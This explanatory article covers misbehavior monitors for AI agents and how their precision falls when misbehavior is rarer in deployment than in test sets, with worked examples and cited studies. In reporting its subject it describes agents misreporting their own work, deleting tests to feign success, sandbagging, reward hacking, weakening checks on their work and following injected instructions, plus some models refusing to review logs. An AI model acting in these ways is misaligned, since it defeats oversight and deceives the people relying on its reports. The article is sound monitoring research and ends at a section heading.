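# Misbehavior monitors trained at one base rate and deployed at another

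## The two base rates a monitor meets

A misbehavior monitor is a program that scores what an AI system does and raises an alarm when the score is high. The system is often an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and sending messages. An agent may misbehave by deleting a failing test and reporting success, or by following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. People don't have time to read every session (one complete agent run or conversation), so the monitor scores them all and people read the few it flags.

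The base rate is the share of cases that are truly misbehavior. It is low in ordinary use but high in the data developers use to train and test monitors, because staging attacks is much quicker than finding real ones. If one session in a thousand is bad, a team that wants a thousand bad examples from its own traffic has to label about a million sessions. Because the base rate is lower in deployment, some of the figures measured in testing no longer hold there.

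### From a score to an alarm

The easiest monitor to build is a language model with a prompt. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested one released by Meta, AlignmentCheck, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the latest step serves some purpose other than the user's. It flags the whole session if the model answers yes at any step.

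A developer can also train a separate classifier on labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most advanced models, but that those that work on text can add substantial delay and compute. An alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the millions of internal numbers it computes while producing each answer. Because the model has already computed these numbers, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that a probe needs roughly a millionth of the compute of a separate language-model monitor. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) notes that more elaborate probes and fine-tuned models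 can detect more but need more compute.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes what an operator deploys as a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold. A monitor may produce a score for each action in a session. The aggregation rule turns those scores into one, often by taking the highest, and the monitor raises an alarm if that score is at or above the threshold. The operator decides what the alarm does, such as stopping the agent, blocking a request or calling a person. In one system that OpenAI describes for long-running agents, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm in that system interrupts the work. In other systems, it may take up half an hour of a reviewer's time.

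### Four outcomes

In this example, a service runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 0.1% misbehave. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the good ones. Every session falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it misbehaved and whether the monitor flagged it.

| | Misbehaving | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 true alarms | 999 false alarms | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 missed detections | 98,901 correctly passed | 98,911 |
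| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of misbehaving sessions that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100. Other authors call it recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign sessions that the monitor flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 90 out of 1,089, or a little over 8%. The base rate is 100 out of 100,000.

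People confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. The first is the number of false alarms divided by the number of benign cases, and the second is the same number divided by the total number of alarms. Here the false-alarm rate is 1%, but about 92% of the alarms are false. A buyer who hears "1% false positives" and expects one wasted review in a hundred will greatly underestimate how many reviews are wasted.

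On a test set of 1,000 bad sessions and 1,000 good ones, the same monitor at the same threshold raises 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of almost 99%. Precision is higher here only because the good sessions, which produce all the false alarms, no longer outnumber the bad ones by a thousand to one.

The example monitor is strong by published standards. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, found that the best of its simple prompted monitors caught around 80% to 90% of bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, five times the rate in the example. METR also reported AUROC, the probability that a random bad case scores above a random benign one. It was 0.96 for detecting reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and 0.91 for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors across test sets but cannot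 be used to predict the number of false alarms. It also averages over all thresholds, including some that no operator would use. In one of Gao's tests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%.

### Test sets and traffic

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that score an agent's record of tool calls. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, with several sets close to half. No evaluation varied this share, so none could show how the alarms change as attacks get rarer. The auditors relied on targeted searches and may have missed better evaluations.

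The base rate in real traffic is different. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) ran a language-model judge for the research group Transluce over 4,990 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers agreed to share, and 3,671 from Transluce's own work. Among other behaviors, the judge looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production. The judge found severe evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 95, and in 0.0% of Transluce's, which after rounding means at most one case.

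The same judge, applying the same definition, found very different base rates in two sets of coding sessions. The longer account in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* suggests some reasons to expect this. An agent cannot evade review in a session that has no review step. A single user also supplied almost half of the severe cases in the public data, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without that user, the public figure would fall from 1.9% to closer to 1%, so an operator who uses the 1.9% figure is using a rate that partly reflects one person's working habits.

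Most of the test sets in the audit concern agents attacked by an outsider, while Transluce counted agents that misbehaved during ordinary work. Neither source measures how often attacks succeed in the field, though Abbasi and colleagues also expect successful attacks to be a small and unknown share of real sessions. The comparison is therefore inexact, but a test set that is half attacks has a base rate about 25 times the higher of Transluce's two figures.

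The base rate appears to be even lower at OpenAI. In March 2026 the company reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of trajectories, its word for the recorded runs of its internal coding agents. That is at most one alert per ten thousand runs. The true base rate could be higher or lower than this, because the alert count includes false alarms and omits missed misbehavior, and the total doesn't show which error is larger.

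The example monitor raises 1,089 alarms a day. Treating its alarm rate as the base rate would give 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If the agents stopped misbehaving altogether, it would still raise about 1,000 alarms a day. A very strict monitor would lead to an underestimate. If it caught ten of the 100 bad sessions and raised no false alarms, the estimate would be 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. OpenAI's figure could be above or below the real rate. It also covers only one grade of severity, and an alert's grade is a judgment that can be wrong.

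Even when the judge is a capable model, a large share of the misbehavior it flags can be false. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract episodes of misalignment from the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions, with instructions to prefer precision over completeness. It extracted 29,896 episodes, and a second pass, which checked whether the conversation supported each claim, kept 16,118. The first count alone would have overstated the rate by more than 80%. Zhang's figures went through a similar filter, with a second model arguing against each severe verdict, and the rubric required the judge to treat unknowns as not severe. Zhang's figures are therefore much better than a raw alert count, though they are still a judge's verdicts.

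### What counts, and what gets counted

Tang and colleagues defined misalignment broadly, as any breakdown that drew a correction or pushback from the developer. Misalignment was common by that definition, occurring in 34% of sessions that followed a clean session in the same repository and 52% of those that followed a misaligned one. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in only 11 episodes in the entire dataset, or at most 0.05% of sessions. Some of the dataset's sessions come from SWE-chat, the public collection in which Zhang's judge found severe evasion 1.9% of the time.

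The base rate of "misbehavior" by coding agents is therefore between one in two and one in two thousand, depending on how the word is defined. The low end is also uncertain, because the model that graded damage agreed with the experts' final label on only 64% of a sample of 100 episodes, and a few wrong grades matter when the total is 11. An operator has to choose a definition before looking for a number, because combining a detection rate measured on flagrant sabotage with a base rate measured on developer complaints gives a precision that doesn't describe any actual monitor.

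The base rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition. Suppose each session in the example contains 50 actions, and each bad session contains exactly one bad action. The base rate per action is then 100 in five million, or 0.002%. Suppose also that the sessions come from 10,000 users. If the 100 bad sessions belong to 100 different people, 1% of users are affected. If the same 100 sessions all belong to two heavy users, the figure is 0.02%. The concentration in Transluce's public data suggests that the second case is plausible.

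Comparisons between products can also change depending on whether misalignments are counted by turn or by session. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 misalignments per user turn in a code editor and 0.051 on the command line. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user turns compared with three, so counting by session would probably narrow the gap.

Error rates also change with the unit. If a benign session contains *n* independent chances to raise an alarm, each with false-alarm probability *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm in the session is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao calculates that when *p* = 5%, the session's false-alarm rate is 22.6% with five chances, 40.1% with ten, and 64.2% with twenty. To keep to 1% per session over 50 independent actions, the example monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per action.

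Actions within a session are rarely independent, since an odd-looking task tends to produce odd-looking actions throughout. Without independence, ten actions that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm can give a session false-alarm rate anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the developer can't calculate the session rate from the per-action rate alone. If people review sessions, the developer has to measure false alarms per session and use a per-session base rate too.

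A monitor's base rate also depends on its place in the queue. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then human response. If the example monitor were the first layer of such a system and passed on only what it flagged, the second layer would receive 1,089 sessions a day, 90 of them bad. Its base rate would be about 8%, more than eighty times that of the unfiltered traffic. The benign sessions it received would be those the first monitor had mistaken for bad ones.

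### When only the base rate changes

Under label shift, the base rate of bad sessions differs between the test and deployment, but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If *y* is whether a session is bad and *s* is its score, P(*y*) changes and P(*s* | *y*) does not. Tests on staged attacks depend on this assumption to be useful. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold are each computed within one class, so they stay the same in deployment, as does AUROC. Precision depends on the mix of classes, so it changes with the base rate, but a short formula gives it for any base rate from the detection and false-alarm rates.

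The assumption can fail even when the base rate doesn't change. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on the tools an agent called and on features such as session length. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 77% of attacked sessions, 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions, and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are benign sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. They then held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the mix of benign sessions. Precision was 0.117 when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard. Correcting for the base rate would not have removed any of this threefold difference.

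The mix of bad cases can also change, sometimes at the same time as the base rate. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per user turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, a growing share of it consisted of agents breaking explicit constraints or misreporting their own work, and a shrinking share consisted of faulty code. A monitor tested on the early sessions and run on the late ones would have faced both a lower base rate and a different mix of bad cases. If it was better at detecting faulty code than false reports, its detection rate would have fallen even though the monitor and its threshold stayed the same.

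## Working out how many alarms will be true

An operator who knows a monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate can calculate its precision at any base rate, as long as those two rates stay the same in deployment. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a bad session into the probability of a bad session given an alarm.

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share *b* of all sessions is bad and the monitor flags a share *d* of those, so true alarms make up *b* × *d* of all sessions. Benign sessions make up 1 − *b* of the total and the monitor flags a share *f* of them, so false alarms make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

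precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the running example, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%, which matches the 90 true alarms out of 1,089.

The rule is easier to apply with odds, the number of bad sessions for each good one. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 999. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives the odds after an alarm:

odds after an alarm = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

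Here *b* / (1 − *b*) depends only on the traffic, and *d* / *f*, the likelihood ratio, depends only on the monitor. For the example monitor, the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 90 whatever they were before.

| Base rate | Odds before an alarm | Odds after an alarm | True alarms per 100,000 sessions | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
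| 50% | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1.1 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 11 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 111 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If the base rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the number of true alarms falls a hundredfold, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because almost all sessions are benign in both cases. When bad sessions are this rare, precision is roughly the base rate times the likelihood ratio, so an operator who overestimates the base rate tenfold will overestimate precision almost tenfold.

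Lowering the false-alarm rate helps precision much more than raising the detection rate. If the example monitor caught all 100 bad sessions instead of 90, its precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. If it instead kept its detection rate and cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, precision would rise to 47%.

A monitor with a precision of 8% can still be useful. A reviewer who reads all 1,089 flagged sessions finds 90 bad ones, and would have to read about 90,000 sessions picked at random to find as many. The absence of an alarm is also informative, because it multiplies the odds that a session is bad by (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*), or about a tenth. Around one unflagged session in 9,900 is therefore bad, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

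A flag from a second monitor multiplies the odds again. If the second monitor also had a ratio of 90 and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 89% of the sessions that both flagged would be bad. But two monitors that read the same transcript will probably misjudge some of the same sessions, so the operator has to measure the second monitor's ratio on sessions that the first has flagged.

### The base-rate fallacy

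Most people who hear that a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and flags 1% of good ones would guess a precision far above 8%. Psychologists call this neglect of the base rate the base-rate fallacy. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. They told some participants that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Participants gave nearly the same answers in both cases.

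Maya Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied a problem about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. A witness who identifies cabs correctly 80% of the time says the cab belonged to a company that runs 15% of the city's cabs. The odds are 15 to 85 before the testimony and the likelihood ratio is 80% / 20%, or 4, so the probability that the witness is right is 41%. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel argued that people set aside information that seems less relevant, and a statistic about the whole city seems less relevant than testimony about this cab. People who see a monitor's test results may set aside the base rate in the same way, because it describes only the traffic and not the monitor.

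Gerd Gigerenzer argued that percentages cause much of the difficulty with these problems. In a 1995 study, he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people the same kind of problem either as percentages or as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in one population. The share who reasoned correctly rose from about one in six with percentages to nearly half with natural frequencies. "Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are true" is a natural frequency. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, uses the same format to explain the base-rate fallacy. In its example, 8 of 100 user queries are malicious. A detector that is right 90% of the time on each class flags about 7 of those 8 and about 9 of the 92 harmless ones, so only 44% of its alarms are true.

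Jonathan Koehler disputed the stronger claims about the fallacy in a 1996 review. He argued that people rarely ignore base rates completely, and that the weight they give to base rates depends on how the problem is presented. But even with natural frequencies, about half of the participants in the 1995 study got the answer wrong, so writing out the calculation is safer than guessing in either format.

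Axelsson (1999) introduced computer security researchers to the fallacy in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection systems search a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson assumed a site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day and faces up to two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. With two attempts a day, about 20 of the million records contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

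At that base rate, if a system detects every bad record and flags 1 in 100,000 good ones, two thirds of its alarms are true. If it detects only 70% of bad records, 58% of its alarms are true. The drop is small because the false-alarm rate has much more influence on the share of true alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then respond to an alarm. Axelsson also doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching half of the intrusions.

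Axelsson called these probabilities subjective. The number of intrusions was a guess, and the ten records per intrusion came from an earlier study of a single operating system. The required rate of 1 false alarm in 100,000 is also per log record, which is a very small unit. If rates are counted per session instead, the example monitor could reach the same two-thirds precision with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

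The example has exactly Axelsson's base rate when counted by action. A monitor that raises a separate alarm for each action would therefore need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true, even if it caught all the misbehavior. That rate allows 50 false alarms a day over five million actions.

### Which metrics depend on the base rate

Any metric that combines counts of bad and benign cases, such as precision, depends on the base rate, while the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC do not. The table below gives several metrics for the example monitor.

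| Metric | At a base rate of 50% | At a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The example monitor's accuracy improves as bad sessions get rarer, because the monitor is better at passing good sessions than at catching bad ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, which is more accurate than the example monitor.

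F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it falls when precision does. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts match the truth, using all four cells of the outcome table. It can look stable if the base rate changes only a little. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that detect fabricated references in papers, reports that the coefficient moved by at most 0.03 between two of its test sets, which were 54% and 62.5% fabricated. The example monitor's coefficient falls by more than two thirds when the base rate drops from 50% to 0.1%.

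The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate. The curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold changes, and a monitor that scores at random has an area about equal to the base rate. In simulations by Abbasi and colleagues, random scorers averaged an area of 0.022 at a 2% attack rate and 0.102 at 10%. So an area of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test set but excellent when one session in a thousand is bad.

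Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area to AUROC when bad cases are rare, because it shows when false alarms outnumber true ones. McDermott and colleagues question that preference in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), as Abbasi and colleagues note. AUROC falls by the same amount each time a benign case outscores a bad one, while the precision-recall area falls more for mistakes near the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues argue that this weighting can favor improvements for groups in which bad cases are more common. Suppose a company runs one monitor over two products, with base rates of 2% and 0.01%. If it picks the monitor with the largest precision-recall area, it could end up with the one that works best on the first product, even if that monitor does badly on the second.

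Extra weight on the top of the ranking suits an operator who will read only the highest-scoring sessions, but it is a problem for one who has to protect both products equally. Rarity alone isn't enough reason to choose one area over the other, and Abbasi and colleagues report both.

Siblini and colleagues (2020) give a method for calculating the area under the precision-recall curve at any chosen base rate. At each threshold, the method calculates precision from the chosen base rate and the detection and false-alarm rates on the full test set. It then averages these precisions, weighting each by the increase in the detection rate from the previous, stricter threshold. Two monitors can then be compared at the same base rate even if their test sets contain different proportions of misbehavior, though differences in the cases themselves remain.

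A tester could instead discard attacks until the test set had the chosen base rate, but that wastes data. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues did this, and the uncertainty interval for one detector at a 2% attack rate was 2.46 times as wide as it was without discarding any.

### Monitors tested at lower base rates

That detector is the simple one trained on tool calls and session features. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on 831 attacked and 825 benign sessions from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. On the test set it flagged 77.1% of the attacked sessions and 19.2% of the benign ones, so about 80% of its alarms were true. Its AUROC was 0.879.

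At a 2% attack rate, the same detector would have a precision of 0.076, or 12 false alarms for each true one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.004. The 0.076 figure assumes that 27% of benign sessions are hard negatives, as in the test set.

Two monitors with almost the same AUROC can have very different precision. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompted monitor, with two different language models on recorded agent runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The detection rates were also close, at 90.0% and 88.3%. But the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign runs, while the Claude version flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision is therefore 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude.

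The advantage disappeared on the other benchmark, AgentDrift, where the Claude version flagged 31.3% of benign sessions and its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.054, lower than Llama's 0.073. A monitor's likelihood ratio is therefore specific to the kind of traffic it was measured on. The 0.320 figure is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.203 to 0.591, partly because the test included only 392 benign runs.

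F1 on a balanced test can rank monitors in the wrong order. *PreAct-Bench* gives a monitor only the steps before an agent's first openly unethical action and tests whether it can predict that such an action is coming. Its main metric is F1 on matched ethical and unethical cases. The smallest general model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 without reasoning, the same score a monitor would get on a balanced set by flagging everything. The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored only 0.455 because it missed 62% of the unethical cases. But at a base rate of 8%, about 90% of gpt-oss-120B's alarms would be true, compared with 8% for a monitor that flags everything.

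*PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8% because that is roughly the share of malicious queries in studies of real chatbot users, and it acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both conditions overall. GPT-5.4 came close, with no false alarms and a miss rate of 31%, and met both on the academic cases alone. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

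A base rate of 8% is still high for deployment. At that rate, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a precision of 0.892, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 95, close to the example monitor's 90. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 9%. GPT-5.4's perfect precision would probably fall too, because the benchmark is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few in a thousand. If GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate were 3 in 1,000, about 19% of its alarms would be true at a base rate of 0.1%.

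The citation checkers that Kim and colleagues tested show the same problem with F1. The main comparison covered thirteen checkers, twelve of them language models without search tools, on 1,119 references, of which 54% were fabricated or altered. False-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest false-alarm rate but got an F1 of 0.727, higher than the 0.627 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of Gemini's alarms would be true, compared with fewer than 3% of DeepSeek's.

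When Kim and colleagues varied the base rate from 1% to 5%, the order of the checkers by precision hardly changed. In the odds formula, changing the base rate multiplies every checker's odds by the same factor, so the likelihood ratio alone determines which has the highest precision. Some smaller models flagged more than 95% of all references. Their likelihood ratio was close to 1, so a reviewer learned almost nothing from their alarms.

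The checker with the highest precision, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may still be the wrong one to use, because it missed more than half of the fabricated references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 15.4%. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 references, of which 200 are fabricated. Gemini would catch about 95 of the fabrications and raise 490 false alarms, while Claude would catch about 181 and raise about 1,510. Each additional fabrication caught comes with about 12 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is and how many alarms the reviewers can check.

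When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 call a reference-checking tool, its detection rate reached 99%, but its false-alarm rate rose about 3.4-fold, to 43%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, though every database lacks some real papers. In a two-stage system, a rule-based program settled the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Sonnet, which kept the detection rate at 99% and cut the false-alarm rate to 3.7%. At a base rate of 2%, about 35% of this system's alarms would be true. Kim and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because they developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

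Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well newer models detect misbehavior by agents. They reran METR's tests on its human-reviewed agent transcripts with two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three new ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky behavior by agents working for real users. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

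Even with these high detection rates, a false-alarm rate of 5% means that most alarms will be false when misbehavior is rare. The likelihood ratio for sandbagging is 80% / 5%, or 16. At a base rate of 2%, about a quarter of the alarms would be true. In the running example, with a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones a day, a precision of 1.6%. Perfect detection would increase precision only to 2%.

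Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is on average, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The estimate has to be corrected for false alarms, because at a base rate of 0.1% their sandbagging monitor would flag about fifty times as many sessions as actually contain sandbagging.

### Restating a published result

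To estimate precision (the share of alarms that are true) in their own traffic from a balanced test, an operator needs the test's detection rate and false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate, then multiplying by the odds of misbehavior in that traffic, gives the odds that an alarm is true. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives the precision.

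In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise safety violations in code, such as deliberately insecure programs. On test cases of that kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, and it flagged only 3% of benign cases. With equal numbers of good and bad cases, 97% of its alarms would be true. At the running example's base rate, it would catch all 100 bad sessions but raise 2,997 false alarms, so only 3.2% of its alarms would be true.

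The table restates this result and several others at three base rates, assuming that the published rates carry over.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 1% | 99% | 65% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned code monitor (Yang and colleagues) | 100% | 3% | 97% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88.3% | 3.8% | 96% | 32% | 2.3% |
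| Best monitors, sandbagging (Hall and Thompson) | 80% | 5% | 94% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, references (Kim and colleagues) | 47.6% | 5.0% | 90% | 16% | 0.9% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 90.0% | 17.3% | 84% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Tool-call detector, AgentDrift (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

On balanced data, every monitor in the table has a precision between 80% and 99%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the best is about twenty times as precise as the worst, and none reaches 10%.

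When a publication omits the false-alarm rate, the operator can often use the published precision instead. On a balanced test, the odds of misbehavior before an alarm are 1 to 1, so the odds after an alarm equal the likelihood ratio. A published precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the ratio is 9. At a base rate of 0.1%, that ratio gives a precision of 0.9%. If the test set wasn't balanced, the operator divides the odds after an alarm by the odds in the test set to get the ratio.

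F1 and accuracy are harder to use. If a balanced test reports F1 and the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate is 2*d* / F1 − 1 − *d*. If it reports accuracy and *d*, the false-alarm rate is 1 + *d* − 2 × accuracy. Both formulas subtract nearly equal numbers, so a small rounding error can change the result a lot. For the example monitor, an F1 printed as 0.94 could be anything from 0.935 to 0.945, so the false-alarm rate could be anything from 0.5% to 2.5%. Over that range, precision at a base rate of 0.1% falls from 16% to 3.5%.

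Small test sets cause a similar problem. Suppose the example monitor's false-alarm rate of 1% comes from 10 false alarms on 1,000 benign sessions. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. That uncertainty hardly matters on balanced data, where precision stays between 98% and 99.5%, but at a base rate of 0.1%, precision could be from 5% to 16%. An operator who expects rare misbehavior therefore needs many more benign test cases than a balanced test set of ordinary size contains.

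Even a monitor with no false alarms in testing can have low precision in deployment. A text classifier trained by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of the 825 benign sessions in the AgentDrift test set, but its true false-alarm rate could have been about 0.4%. With its detection rate of 76%, that would mean a precision of about 15% at a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier had probably also learned to recognise how the AgentDrift data was generated, since it did no better than chance at ranking sessions from AgentDojo.

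The operator also has to check that the published test gave the monitor the same prompt and the same information as it has in deployment. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a published rate no longer applies once someone edits the prompt. METR found that access to an agent's written reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. A service that doesn't store its agents' reasoning therefore can't assume the published detection rate for sandbagging.

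An operator who knows something about the mix of cases can include it in the calculation. The code monitor trained by Yang and colleagues missed 86% of cases in which a model exploited a loophole in a coding task. If half of the 100 bad sessions a day were loophole cases and half were safety violations in code, the monitor would catch 57 of them. With false alarms still at 3%, precision would be 1.9% instead of 3.2%. The operator can average false alarm rates for benign sessions in the same way when a test reports them separately for ordinary cases and hard negatives.

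The base rate is often the least certain number in the calculation, so it helps to try several values. Zhang found severe cases of agents overselling their success in around 2% of real coding sessions, about the same rate as monitor evasion. At that base rate, about 65% of the example monitor's alarms would be true. If an operator planned for a 2% base rate but the actual rate was 0.1%, one alarm in twelve would be true.

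## Choosing the training ratio and correcting the scores

The example monitor's precision of 8.3% is an average over all its alarms, and some alarms are much more likely to be true than others. Many monitors give each session a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability of misbehavior, so an operator might use it to decide which alarms to review first. But if the developer trained the monitor on data that was half misbehavior, a score of 0.95 means at best a 95% chance of misbehavior in traffic with the same ratio. In ordinary traffic the true chance is far lower, so the operator has to correct the scores for the training ratio the developer chose.

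### Why developers balance the classes

At a base rate of 0.1%, training for the fewest errors can produce a monitor that never raises an alarm, because such a monitor is 99.9% accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated medical risk models for an event that affects 1% of patients. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the median model detected none of the events, because almost no patient's risk was above 0.5. The models could still rank patients by risk, and lowering the cut-off raised the detection rate.

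Many developers avoid the problem by giving both classes equal influence in training. Undersampling discards benign examples at random until the classes are the same size. Oversampling repeats bad examples or, in the popular SMOTE method, creates synthetic ones by blending the features of two similar real ones. Class weights make each bad example count for more in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, without changing the data. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model with weights of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else, so each person in the first group counted as much as 124 in the second.

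Collecting similar numbers of each class also saves money. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, used 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They show that a researcher can collect every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, correct the estimates, and lose little accuracy while saving up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection. Each additional peaceful pair adds less information than the last, so when collection is costly they seldom recommend more than about two to five peaceful pairs for each war.

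Benign examples are easier to collect than bad ones. In the example service, 99.9% of sessions are benign, so a developer can use unreviewed sessions as benign examples and accept that one in a thousand is mislabeled. The developer may have thousands of benign examples and only a handful of bad ones, and has to decide whether to train on all the benign ones.

### How many benign examples to use

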